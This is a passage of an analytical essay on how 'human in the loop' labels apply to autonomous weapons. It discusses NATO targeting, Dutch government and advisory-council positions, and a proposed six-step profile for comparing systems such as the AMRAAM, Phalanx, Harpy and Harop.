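Ekelhof excludes self-defence from her analysis because it involves less time to plan, fewer policy constraints and no elaborate targeting process. She names the Phalanx, the Patriot air defence system and Israel's Iron Dome among the excluded systems. NATO's targeting procedures similarly do not cover close combat or limit anyone's right to self-defence, and its doctrine has a separate category, "combat engagement", for fights too immediate for even dynamic targeting. The law still applies outside the targeting process. Belgium entered a reservation because one of NATO's diagrams seemed to suggest that the law does not apply to self-defence.

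This limit is sensible for a study of targeting, but in a debate about autonomous weapons it leaves out the main use so far of weapons that find and attack targets by themselves, which is defence against incoming missiles and aircraft. No validation board or analyst has reviewed the particular missile that a Phalanx shoots down. Engineers wrote the criteria for a threat and the crew selected automatic mode, but those decisions concern a type of object rather than a particular one. They support Ekelhof's general point that control begins before the weapon fires, but they are not the process she describes.

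### A type of target and a particular object

The difference between types and particular objects also causes problems outside self-defence. In the F-16 case, the analysts, the validation board and the commander all considered the compound that the bombs later hit. With the Harpy, a drone that searches an area for radars, staff may decide during planning that enemy air defence radars are military objectives worth attacking and that the Harpy suits the task. They have then approved a type of target without deciding whether the signal the drone later picks up comes from such a radar, or whether a family lives beside it.

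Some of NATO's filters work well on a type of target. The council already approves groups of targets, and a commander can rank air defences above supply depots without looking at any particular radar. Other filters need a specific object in a known place. A collateral damage analyst has to know what is near the target, and the definition of positive identification includes location. If nobody knows which radar the drone will find, the staff can estimate the risk of collateral damage only for the search area as a whole.

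Sari agrees with Ekelhof that selection happens throughout the cycle. But he distinguishes an operator's choice of a target category from the system's discovery of a particular object in that category, and asks whether "selecting a target" means one or both. If it means both, people and machines share the selection. If it means only finding the particular object, the machine does all of it, but only because that definition leaves out what people contributed. He also expects autonomous weapons to take over only a few tasks near the end of the cycle, such as comparing a detected object with a target profile, the stored description of what the weapon should look for. So Ekelhof can be right that most selection happens in planning, even if a particular radar is picked out later.

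Ekelhof gives the example of a hospital that an armed group uses as a command centre. A week later, the command centre may have moved and local people may be coming back. Even if staff approved that particular building during planning, it might no longer be a lawful target on the day of the attack. Ekelhof uses the case to show that analysis has to continue throughout an operation. It also shows that someone or something has to notice when a planning decision no longer holds.

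### Her later replies

Ekelhof's ICRC post, published a few months after the article, answers those who want to concentrate on the operator. The campaign group Article 36 holds that a person who merely presses a button in response to a computer's prompt, without real awareness, does not have meaningful control. The F-16 pilot arguably fails that standard, even though the mission is routine and the aircraft is crewed. Ekelhof concludes that whether the pilot has meaningful control may be the wrong question. She would ask how the military organisation as a whole keeps control over the critical decisions. Her answer is "distributed control", spread over many people and sometimes machines. Ekelhof also argues against treating meaningful human control as the only or best way to describe the human role in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

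This is a strong reply to the view that the last button press is what counts. It is weaker when a weapon is given a type of target instead of a specific one. The pilot lacked awareness of the target, but the compound was a fixed place that several other people had examined. With a Harpy drone, the staff know the type of radar and the area, but nobody may have considered the particular radar it hits, even if a hundred people share control.

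Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, an infographic for the UN's disarmament research institute, draw the process as an iceberg. The use of the weapon is the visible tip, and the political, strategic and operational decisions lie below it. They also include tactical decisions and list legal considerations at every level, so they don't treat planning as settling everything. They add that the environment, the weather and the time available can limit what people can decide at any level. The infographic excludes self-defence and combat engagement, so it doesn't cover the Phalanx either.

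*NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) concluded that armed forces could lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, if they followed steps like NATO's and people still decided when and how to use each system under the conditions at the time. For example, they could restrict a radar-hunting drone to a stretch of open sea where recent surveillance had shown only warships, for the next half hour. Approving the target type would then come close to approving each object the drone might find, though it would not if the drone were over a town or still searching after six hours.

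## Where the loop is drawn around a weapon

Planners who confine a radar-hunting drone to a stretch of open sea largely determine what it can hit, but they count as in the loop only if the loop includes planning. Much more ordinary weapons raise the same problem. In a 2024 article for the magazine Providence, Joseph Chapa, a US defence official, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991.

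A fighter pilot uses the aircraft's radar to pick out a track (the radar's record of something in the air), establishes by various means that it is hostile, and releases the missile. Without further help from the pilot, the missile flies to a preset volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the target again, calculates the best course to intercept it and destroys it.

For the same missile, pilot and target, Chapa says there is no human in the loop if the loop is the missile's choice of course, but there is one if the loop includes the pilot's decision to attack that track and release the weapon.

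Both boundaries are useful, because an engineer who wants to know why a missile missed will examine its flight, while an investigator who wants to know why it was fired will examine what happened in the cockpit. But after its release, the missile has to steer and also use a different radar to find the aircraft the pilot identified. If a second aircraft has flown into the space where the missile starts searching, the missile could pick up that one instead. The part of the attack without a human therefore includes something close to choosing a target, even though the pilot has already chosen one.

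### Chains inside chains

The missile's flight is part of the engage step of the pilot's kill chain, but during that step the missile itself repeats most of the six steps.

| Step | Pilot's chain | Missile's chain, inside the pilot's engage step |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The aircraft's radar detects an object | The missile's radar searches a volume of space |
| Fix | The pilot establishes that the object is hostile | The missile's radar picks up an object and locates it |
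| Track | The aircraft's radar follows the object | The missile's radar follows the object |
| Target | The pilot decides to attack with this missile | Software calculates a course |
| Engage | The pilot releases the missile | The missile flies the course and explodes |
| Assess | The pilot or someone else judges the result | None, since the missile is gone |

In Chapa's account, nothing in the missile's chain corresponds to the pilot's judgement that the track is hostile. The missile can find an object at roughly the predicted position, but the pilot supplies the reason for attacking it.

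Weapons have worked like this for a long time. The Advisory Council on International Affairs describes a German torpedo of the Second World War that ran for 400 metres, switched on microphones and then corrected its course towards the sound of a ship's propeller. The crew had picked a ship, but the torpedo would presumably have followed the sound of another ship's propeller too.

Smaller loops run inside the missile's chain. A later advisory report by the Advisory Council on International Affairs includes a diagram of an autonomous system going through an OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model devised by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. The system takes in sensor data, works out which actions are possible and what effect each would have, picks the one that best serves its goal, and acts. Its action changes the situation, so the system starts again. William Marra and Sonia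 McNeil, whom DiNapoli cites, point out that a machine may repeat this loop hundreds or thousands of times in one mission.

The pilot's whole engagement fits inside the fifth phase of NATO's targeting cycle, so one missile shot can involve loops of at least four sizes: a steering correction, the missile's search, the pilot's engagement and the targeting cycle. People run the engagement and the targeting cycle but take no part in the steering or the search. The same shot can therefore be described as having a human "in the loop" or "out of the loop", depending on which loop the speaker chooses. Chapa complains that many people who use these phrases never say which loop they mean.

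### The narrow loop and the wider loop

In joint advice from 2015, the Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law tried to deal with this by naming two loops. The narrow loop covers selecting and engaging a specific target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, including the decision to deploy the weapon.

The narrow loop is still larger than the smallest loop in Chapa's example, because it includes the selection of the target. If a person has selected the target, the two bodies count the human as in the loop, even for a weapon that nobody can redirect after launch. The AMRAAM would presumably belong in this group. The human is on the loop for the Goalkeeper and out of it for the Harpy. (The wording is loose at one point. The "in the loop" group also takes in weapons that attack "specific types of targets" selected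 by a human, which seems to describe the Harpy as well.)

The two bodies used the loops for different purposes, and classified weapons by the narrow one. They define an autonomous weapon as one that, without human intervention, selects and engages targets that match predefined criteria, after a person has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it starts. Only weapons with the human out of the narrow loop meet this definition.

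However, the two bodies looked to the wider loop for human control. People decide what type of target the weapon may attack, in which area and for how long, so they are involved even when they are out of the narrow loop. "In reality, the weapon does not make any decisions", the two bodies wrote, because it follows human rules in response to signals from its sensors. This goes too far, since no person chooses which radar a Harpy hits. But the restrictions are real decisions, and the two bodies expected the commander who makes them to know, before deploying the weapon, how likely it is to misread what its sensors pick up and whether its software leaves room for attacks on false targets.

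They took the phrase "beyond the wider loop" from an article by Sean Welsh and used it only for cases where people no longer take part in the targeting process either. They called these weapons fully autonomous.

The Dutch foreign and defence ministers adopted the scheme in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert, 2016). They accepted the definition and the distinction between autonomous weapons, where people are in the wider loop, and fully autonomous weapons, where people are beyond it. They also agreed that no new rules were necessary. According to the advice, an attack that follows the full targeting process is under meaningful human control, because people make informed and conscious choices about the target, the weapon and the circumstances. A weapon like the Harpy could therefore be both autonomous and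 under meaningful human control.

The ministers rejected fully autonomous weapons, while noting that none existed yet. They considered a moratorium unworkable. Only five of the 121 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss these weapons, had supported one.

### If every weapon has a human in the loop

The wider loop doesn't distinguish between existing weapons, because all of them have a human in it. The AMRAAM, the Goalkeeper and the Harpy get three different labels on the narrow loop but the same label on the wider one. A land mine gets that label too, because somebody decided to lay it. DiNapoli quotes an extreme version of the wider view from James Baker's book *The Centaur's Dilemma* (2020). Baker holds that with AI a human is always in the loop in some way, because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine.

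If the loop includes the decision to launch, every weapon has a human in the loop, so the label can't separate one weapon from another and a promise to keep a human in the loop can't be broken. Chapa has lost count of the events at which American defence officials reassured an audience that policy always requires a human in the loop. He points out that policy has never required this for non-nuclear weapons. But with the loop defined this broadly, the officials would almost certainly be right about what happens in practice.

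The Dutch bodies' definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the narrow loop, so they never classified weapons by the wider one. But they and the government did use the wider loop to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, and the same difficulty arises there. The only unacceptable weapons were ones that did not exist, and the two bodies could not see why any state would want them.

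*Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016), published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, contains members' questions and the ministers' answers. GroenLinks, the green party, objected that the government was wrongly aiming for control "in the wider loop" when it should be demanding at least control "on the loop". The party also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. If the loop is drawn narrowly, the party's minimum would rule out the Harpy but allow the Goalkeeper and probably the AMRAAM, so it would at least distinguish between existing weapons.

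Other parties had related worries. Labour asked whether the wider loop was an extra category that created more room between the usual three. The liberal party D66 passed on the peace organisation PAX's criticism that criteria programmed in advance can quickly go out of date in a war. The Socialists raised the case of a weapon that stays in the air for a long time while the situation below changes, so somebody may need to abort.

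The ministers answered that an autonomous weapon is used only at the end of the fifth of NATO's six phases, after people have planned the attack and before they assess the result. If there is enough human control before and after, and the attack is lawful, the weapon can in principle select and attack targets autonomously. When the Socialists asked whether human control at the moment of selection and attack was crucial, the ministers said no, because weapons that select and attack targets themselves already existed.

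That reply shows that armed forces do without such control, but not whether they should. The ministers were more convincing on changing circumstances. They wrote that a commander who thinks conditions might change in a way that affects the mission should not use the weapon, and that with the technology of the time its use would be lawful in very few situations. But this covers only the changes a commander can anticipate. If a bus full of civilians arrives unexpectedly, the ability to abort may be the only thing that can protect them, and the ministers said explicitly that their definition did not require it.

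GroenLinks also asked about weapons that attack several times. The ministers replied that every attack must be under meaningful human control, and that several attacks by one weapon are essentially no different from single attacks by several weapons. So if one decision to launch covers ten attacks, someone must have judged the conditions for all ten in advance.

### The Dutch drop the term

The wider loop stayed in Dutch policy for several more years. In *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen* (2021), the D66 member Belhaj complained that meaningful human control still had no concrete content and asked for an explicit list of the steps in the targeting process that a person must carry out. The ministers replied in *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Tweede Kamer, 2021), where they repeated that people must always be in the wider loop and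 referred her to the answer of 2016. They said people must have a clear part in programming the characteristics of targets and in deciding to use the weapon, but did not say which of the other steps software could take over.

The two advisory bodies updated their advice later that year. The Advisory Council on International Affairs and its partner committee gave up the loop terms, which they said "have not proved helpful" in international efforts to clarify concepts and rules. They kept their definition of an autonomous weapon but added a scale with five levels, based on work by Noel Sharkey, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini:

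1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. The weapon suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. The weapon selects targets and a person must approve them.
4. The weapon selects and attacks targets while a person can overrule it.
5. The weapon selects and attacks targets on the basis of goals set during planning or activation, with no further human involvement.

The two bodies equated level five with fully autonomous weapons, which they considered unlawful, and urged the government to seek an explicit ban on them. In 2015 they had advised against even a moratorium. For the other levels, they wanted more regulation, with human control built into each stage from design and procurement to use.

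Every level on this scale depends on who selects and attacks the target, so the scale in effect goes back to the narrow loop. The Harpy seems to belong at level five, yet the same advice lists it as semi-autonomous, alongside the remotely flown Reaper drone. The two bodies explain that semi-autonomous weapons cannot change their own programmed criteria and cannot begin to use lethal force without human intervention. For the Harpy, that intervention can only be the decision to launch it. The two bodies were therefore using the wider loop again under another name, which moved the Harpy from the weapons they wanted to ban to those they wanted to buy and regulate.

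In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), the government accepted the recommendation to seek a ban and stopped using the term "wider loop". The ministers now said the main aim of a ban was to preserve human judgement when armed forces use a weapon. They warned that a broad definition might cover the Goalkeeper and the Patriot air defence system, and that a narrow one might have little effect. They also declined to define meaningful human control specifically, because defending a ship against a missile on the open sea requires different limits from fighting in a crowded city. The government had not settled which weapons counted as fully autonomous, though it now supported a ban on them rather than the ban on autonomous weapons that GroenLinks had wanted.

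### Who is responsible

The best defence of the wider loop is that it helps identify the people responsible, even if it can't classify weapons. There is nobody to question in the narrow loop of a Harpy attack, but in the wider loop people approved the type of target, set the search area and ordered the launch. The ministers relied on this in 2016 when they told the Tweede Kamer that there was no accountability gap. They argued that commanders, their subordinates and politicians remained as liable as before, as long as people exercised meaningful control in the wider loop.

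DiNapoli describes the August 2017 collision between the American destroyer *John S. McCain* and a tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. Navy investigators blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy charged the captain and a chief petty officer, but nobody who had developed or introduced the system faced any known consequences. DiNapoli argues that people who look only at the operators overlook everyone who shaped the machine before it reached them.

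Still, a longer list of people does not guarantee that any of them is at fault. In 2016, D66 asked what would happen if a technical failure or programming error led to a war crime. The ministers answered that existing law was sufficient and that new weapons needed extensive realistic testing, which left open who would be responsible for a fault that the tests missed. The two advisory bodies later suggested considering strict state responsibility, especially for technical failures. The state would then be responsible for the damage even if it had done everything it should. Such a rule would be most useful when an investigation of the whole wider loop finds nobody at fault.

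### The wingman that follows plays

New uncrewed aircraft put another layer of machine decisions between the pilot and the missile. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly beside crewed fighters as "loyal wingmen". Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, said in 2022 that the crewed aircraft would be "essentially calling plays", as a coach does in American football. DiNapoli asks whether this puts the pilot in the loop. He observes that we wouldn't normally say a coach who calls a play is in the play, so "on the loop" may seem a better fit. But Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

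Other descriptions of the programme also differ. *Next in Aerial Autonomous Weapons*, an article from the Turkish think tank SETA, describes the operator as "on the loop, but not in it". Anduril, which makes one of the two prototypes, says its aircraft, the Fury, can carry out an entire mission plan independently, including weapons targeting. The Belfer Center (2025) lists the Fury among drones that still need a human in the loop despite their growing abilities.

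The pilot's place in the loop depends largely on what the play contains. If the pilot orders the wingman to attack one particular aircraft, which the pilot has identified as hostile, the pilot has selected the target, as with the AMRAAM. The pilot is then in the narrow loop, even if the wingman decides how to approach and when to fire. If the order is to keep enemy fighters away from the formation, the wingman's software selects the targets. The pilot is then on the narrow loop if there is time to follow events and call off an attack, and out of it otherwise. If the wingman fires a missile like the AMRAAM, the pilot's one order covers two machine chains, because the wingman finds a target and the missile has to find it again.

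DiNapoli adds the case of a wingman that temporarily leaves its mission to deal with an imminent threat to the crewed aircraft. The pilot did not order this and may learn of the shot only afterwards. Enemark (2025) sees an ethical risk in using AI to select and engage targets, as these aircraft might, because a human may be unable to control the use of force adequately or take responsibility for any resulting injustice. It would be hard to hold the pilot responsible for a shot they knew nothing about. Under the wider loop, responsibility would instead fall on whoever approved the rule that let the wingman leave its mission, quite possibly years earlier and with no particular enemy aircraft in mind.

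## Whether one label can describe a many-step system

When a pilot sends out an uncrewed wingman that then fires a missile, people and software split the work of the attack at several points. A single label leaves out most of those divisions. The alternative is to record whether a person or software acts at each step of the kill chain.

### A profile with six entries

A step profile gives each of the six steps one of four settings. It is an illustration for comparing weapons and has no official standing.

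- Human: a person performs the step.
- Approval: a machine proposes something, and nothing happens until a person agrees.
- Veto: a machine acts, and a person can stop it.
- Machine: a machine acts, and nobody can stop it.

If each of six steps can have any of four settings, there are 4 to the power 6, or 4,096, possible profiles, but only three loop labels. Many of these profiles would never occur in practice, but even if only a few dozen did, different profiles would have to share a label.

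A profile is filled in using two conventions. First, the profile concerns the particular object that the weapon attacks, so approving a type of target in advance doesn't give the target step a human setting. Second, if people and machines share a step, that step gets the less human setting. The engage step for the AMRAAM air-to-air missile is therefore "machine", because although a pilot releases the missile, it then searches and homes in with nobody able to stop it.

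This repeats the original problem on a smaller scale because it describes a shared step with one word. Splitting the engage step into release and flight would help but would also raise the number of profiles to 16,384.

### The Harpy and the Harop

The Harpy and its successor, the Harop, are useful to compare because Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes both and they do a similar job. Both are loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they dive into a target and explode. In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, Watts and Bode (2023) pieced together how each works from brochures, press reports and official statements.

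The Harpy recognises enemy radars by frequencies that its users specify before launch. It breaks off its attack and goes back to circling if the radar switches off, but it can't abort for any other reason. It would still attack if a bus parked beside the radar, because its only listed sensor is a radio receiver. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes it as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". Watts and Bode mention work on a data link that would let people designate targets remotely, so some versions may have a different profile.

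The Harop has day and night cameras. Watts and Bode quote the company's account, in which an operator sends the munition from a holding area towards the target area, picks a target on the video and orders the attack. The Harop then tracks the target and dives, and the operator can still call off the attack.

Who finds and identifies the target is less clear. According to IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025), the munition can seek targets in a designated area, "locate and identify them" and plan its attack route, under the supervision of "human-in-the-loop mission control". An operator who supervises and may abort the attack would usually be described as on the loop, but the brochure also uses the phrase "man-in-the-loop attack", which suggests that the operator has to order each strike.

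Sources also have a larger disagreement, over whether the Harop can home in on radars without human intervention. Watts and Bode found analysts who say it can, and Airforce Technology, a trade website, lists an anti-radar homing system among the Harop's equipment. The company's brochure mentions only the camera seeker. If the radar mode exists, the Harop has a second profile much like the Harpy's. Watts and Bode caution that they have not used these weapons or seen them tested, and do not know the rules under which armed forces operate them.

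The profiles below use "?" for entries that the sources leave uncertain.

| Step | AMRAAM | Phalanx, automatic mode | Harpy, without data link | Harop, guided by camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Approval | Veto | Machine | Approval (?) |
| Fix | Approval | Veto | Machine | Approval (?) |
| Track | Veto | Veto | Machine | Veto |
| Target | Human | Veto | Machine | Human |
| Engage | Machine | Veto | Machine | Veto |
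| Assess | Human | Veto | Human (?) | Human (?) |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The AMRAAM gets "approval" for the find and fix steps because, at long range, a computer picks out possible targets and the pilot never sees the aircraft. Scharre and Horowitz describe the pilot judging from radar data, altitude, speed, identification signals and the general situation. "Veto" is a generous label for the Phalanx. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that the crew of such a gun may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement, although they can shut it down afterwards. The Harpy destroys itself, so somebody else presumably has to judge the result, perhaps by listening for the radar to start transmitting again.

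The Harop also shows that a weapon with more human control over the choice of target can have a wider range of targets. An Armenian defence ministry spokesman said that an Azerbaijani Harop hit a bus carrying military volunteers in 2016 and killed seven people. If the Harop works as the company describes, an operator saw that bus on a screen and picked it. A Harpy could not have picked it unless the bus was giving off a radar signal.

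### Three ways back to a single label

To turn a profile into a label, we can treat "human" and "approval" as in the loop, "veto" as on the loop and "machine" as out of the loop. We then need a rule for combining the six entries, and the resulting label depends heavily on which rule we choose.

| Rule | AMRAAM | Phalanx | Harpy | Harop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human decision counts, including activation | In | In | In | In |
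| The least human step counts | Out | On | Out | On |
| Only the target step counts | In | On | Out | In |

If any human decision counts, all 4,096 profiles have a human in the loop, because a human activates the system in every one. The label therefore doesn't distinguish between them, just as it didn't with the wider loop.

Labeling a system by its least human step has the opposite problem. Only 729 profiles contain no "machine" entry, so the other 3,367 are out of the loop. Of those 729, 665 contain a "veto" and are on the loop, which leaves 64 in the loop. The AMRAAM gets the same label as the Harpy and a less human one than the Phalanx, even though a pilot chose the AMRAAM's target and nobody on the ship chose the Phalanx's. An arrow is also out of the loop, since the archer can't call it back. The rule does show whether there is a part of the attack when nobody can respond to a change,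 which matters, but almost every projectile in history has had such a period.

If only the target step counts, 2,048 profiles are in the loop, 1,024 are on the loop and 1,024 are out of the loop. These totals don't describe real arsenals, where some profiles are common and most don't exist, but they show that the rule can distinguish between weapons, including those in the table. The AMRAAM and the Harop attack targets a person has picked, the Phalanx picks its own targets under supervision, and the Harpy picks its own without supervision.

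The labels depend on which step the rule uses. If it used the engage step, the four labels would be the same as under the least-human rule. If it used the assess step, the Harpy would probably be labelled "in the loop", as the AMRAAM is. The fix and target steps give the same labels for these four weapons, so these examples cannot show which of the two steps matters more.

A single label therefore works only if someone specifies which step it describes. Even then, it does not describe the other five steps, which can still vary in 1,024 ways.

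### Tying the labels to specific targets

Scharre and Horowitz keep all three labels but apply them only to "selecting and engaging specific targets". The phrase mentions two functions, but their single test is whether a human has decided that these specific targets are to be engaged. If so, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if nobody can call it back. They also suggest replacing "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" with "self-targeted" and "human-targeted", which would include the step in the name.

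Their main argument is that a definition should identify what is new. Scharre, in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), applied this to a standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group. The group wanted a commander to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack. Scharre replied that, read strictly, this standard would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. He had helped to shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, so he was partly defending his own work. His reply is good if the aim is to define a new class of weapon, but it is weaker as an argument about control, because people may have stopped objecting to an old weapon without having adequate control over it.

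The test also has some support from flight times, which an outsider can check without asking what the operator was thinking. Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars and may have similar sensors. The HARM can fly for only about four and a half minutes, so it would be wasted unless the person firing it already had a particular radar in mind. On the figures they used, the Harpy can stay up for at least 2.7 hours, 36 times as long, and Watts and Bode give nine hours. That is long enough to launch it without a particular radar in mind.

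That check doesn't always settle a weapon's class. The sensor fuzed weapon is an American bomb that scatters small munitions, each of which looks for a hot vehicle beneath it. Scharre classes it as semi-autonomous because the pilot chooses a particular group of vehicles, though not which munition hits which vehicle. He concedes that if a pilot dropped it blindly into an area, the weapon would be selecting its own targets. So the same bomb could change class from one flight to the next. This makes sense if the label is meant to describe an attack, but it is awkward for a treaty under which inspectors count weapons in a warehouse.

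The Mini Harpy, a smaller relative with both a camera and a radar-seeking sensor, has the same problem in its design. IAI offers a "man in the loop" mode, in which the sensor detects a radar and the operator inspects it on video before approving an attack, and a fully autonomous mode, in which the munition attacks by itself. Any label or profile of the Mini Harpy therefore has to specify the mode.

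In 2014, Scharre saw no clear trend towards taking people out of the choice of targets. He noted that the Harop had added a person to that choice, where the Harpy had none, and argued that armed forces have selfish reasons to do this, such as avoiding wasted munitions and hits on their own side. He also expected jamming to force a choice between giving up an attack and letting the machine pick a target. That choice is now a practical one. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* mentions the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly select and engage targets without an operator. The article still places the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons at "target judgment", so it concludes that no different test is needed.

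Horowitz has partly changed his mind. In *No Human-in-the-Loop Required, and Other Myths Dispelled* (2025), he suggests that it may be time to drop the labels "in", "on" and "out" of the loop and speak of human judgment instead. He had worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, and he shares Chapa's frustration with officials who cite a human-in-the-loop requirement. He argues that the labels give the false impression that somebody watches continuously during an attack, and that they blur the difference between a commander's approval of a mission and an operator's control over a weapon.

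Two of Horowitz's examples show what this change loses. In one, a pilot fires a future missile that looks for a target with a computer vision program and that nobody can overrule. In the other, a commander sends out uncrewed aircraft with authority to attack enemy bombers, and the aircraft identify the bombers and fire. Horowitz finds human judgment in both cases because an accountable person authorised the force. But in the second case nobody has picked a specific bomber, which would have been decisive under the 2015 test. Used this way, "human judgment" gives much the same answer as counting any human decision. The phrase may still be better for reminding commanders that they are responsible, which seems to be his main reason for using it.

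The group of weapons affected is sizable. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised defensive systems such as the Phalanx. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026), Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s.

### DiNapoli's case for dropping the labels

DiNapoli has four objections to the loop, and naming a step does not answer all of them.

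Chapa points out that the label depends on where one draws the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. If the loop includes steering and the decision to switch the system on, the driver is in it. If it covers only speed and distance, the driver is on it. DiNapoli expects this problem to get worse as general-purpose AI takes over several tasks at once, because it will be harder to say which system to examine after an accident. Naming the step resolves the cruise control case, because the driver is on the loop for keeping distance and in it for steering. It helps less with software that takes on different steps during a mission, since even a full profile, with a label for each step, would be correct only for a while.

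His objection about quality is harder to answer. A label records that a person is present, whether or not that person understands anything. DiNapoli's example is the C-RAM, a gun that defends bases against rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but a former operator describes this as just pressing a button to authorise the gun, near the limit of human reaction time. By that description, the setting for the target step is "approval" and the human is "in" the loop. Peter W. Singer described the operator of such a gun as having half a second to overrule it, which would make the setting "veto" and put the human "on" the loop. The label changes even though the difference between approval and veto hardly matters with so little time.

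DiNapoli also cites the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who list nine roles a person in the loop may serve. These include correcting errors, slowing the process down, taking the blame and keeping a job. All nine roles get the same label and would also get the same entry in a step profile.

The *John S. McCain* collision illustrates his objection that the loop hides designers, testers and trainers. He borrows Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a badly designed system. A step profile doesn't fix this, because it starts at the find step, after the system has been designed. But the objection is mainly about how people use labels after an accident, and a label that classifies weapons doesn't have to list everyone who might be responsible.

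His last objection is that the loop puts the machine at the centre and people around it. Chapa makes the same point in Providence, arguing that the labels assume the machine has a task and define the person's role in relation to it. Chapa would start with what the person has to do and then ask where a machine can help.

This is good advice for designing a weapon. A designer who begins with "the operator must be able to recognise what is about to be hit" will want a camera and a data link, and might end up with something like the Harop. One who begins with a munition that seeks out radars may leave the operator nothing to do after launch. The advice is weaker as a criticism of classification, because no person picks the radar that a Harpy hits, however we phrase it. The step profile also partly answers the objection, since its rows are tasks in an attack that either a person or a machine might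 perform.

DiNapoli would replace the loop with hybrid systems, in which people and machines are intertwined, and would require meaningful human control over developing, selecting and engaging targets. He asks how people keep control and how much they keep, which addresses the quality of that control in a way that labels do not. His question is also harder to answer. A commander could tell at once whether a person picked the target, but might argue for weeks about whether that person's control was meaningful. Horowitz notes that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing precision weapons receive.

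### Deveraux's rules for use

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, takes the opposite view that "a human is always in the loop". He wants the Department of War to redefine the loop as everything people consider in designing and using a weapon, so that no weapon could fall outside human control. He grants that the three labels may help to describe a weapon's characteristics, but objects that they dominate discussions about when to use it and focus attention on what an operator can do after activation.

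He proposes to regulate that earlier decision under four headings.

- Certification: operators would need a recognised qualification, with coursework and simulated missions like those the army uses to train the observers who call in fire.
- Authority: policy would specify which commander may release which weapon. Weapons that hunt deep in enemy territory might need a division's approval, while a brigade or even a battalion could release less controversial ones.
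- Restrictions: staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
- Accountability: units would investigate every unintended attack and report it, possibly to a database like the one the military keeps for aviation accidents.

Much of Deveraux's checklist is sensible, and it covers things that neither a label nor a profile records. For example, a Harpy that searches a stretch of sea for 30 minutes has the same six entries in its profile as one that searches a coastal city for nine hours, but the checklist would separate them.

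However, the four headings do not depend on the new definition of the loop. They would be just as useful if a human were sometimes out of the loop, a case the new definition makes impossible to describe. Deveraux also still needs a way to decide which weapons require a certified operator and a checklist, and for this he uses the department's existing definition of an autonomous weapon, which is about selecting and engaging targets. His scheme therefore also depends on a named part of the kill chain. He makes an exception for defence against incoming missiles, which he treats as people and machines working as a team, so the Phalanx would be exempt because of its mission, whatever its profile.

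One of his own scenarios shows what rules about use can miss. He imagines autonomous weapons searching for enemy command posts, which they might recognise as tents with heavy radio emissions. Suppose a qualified operator launches one, the right commander approves, and the search area and time limit are reasonable. A field hospital may also consist of tents with busy radios. The restrictions might keep the weapon away from hospitals that staff know about, but whether it attacks one that opened yesterday depends on what the software does at the fix step.

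### What a profile costs

A step profile avoids some of these problems, but it shows only who performs each step, not how well. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents and killed the pilots. Scharre counts the operators' incomplete understanding of the system among the major causes. A better-trained crew using the same settings would have had the same profile. One could add the time available and the information on the operator's screen to each entry, but both vary from one attack to the next, so the profile would soon describe individual attacks rather than the system.

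A profile that labels each step separately is also harder to turn into law. Legislators won't go through 4,096 combinations, so they would probably set minimums for a few steps. Suppose a law required at least "approval" at the target step and at least "veto" at the engage step. That would still allow 1,536 profiles. It would rule out the Harpy, as its drafters might intend, and the Phalanx in automatic mode, which they would probably exempt. It would also rule out the AMRAAM, because nobody can stop the missile after release. If they dropped the engage requirement to allow the AMRAAM, the law would again cover only one step.

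Current proposals already single out one kind of decision. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American policy group ARI, asks Congress to set a statutory minimum for human involvement in "lethal engagement decisions". That is far easier to write into a bill than a table with six rows, but the drafters would have to specify when the engagement decision takes place. For an AMRAAM, it could be when the pilot releases the missile or during the missile's own search.

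## Selecting the target as the deciding step

Most official definitions of autonomous weapons single out the choice of target. Under these definitions, a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage" targets without human intervention.

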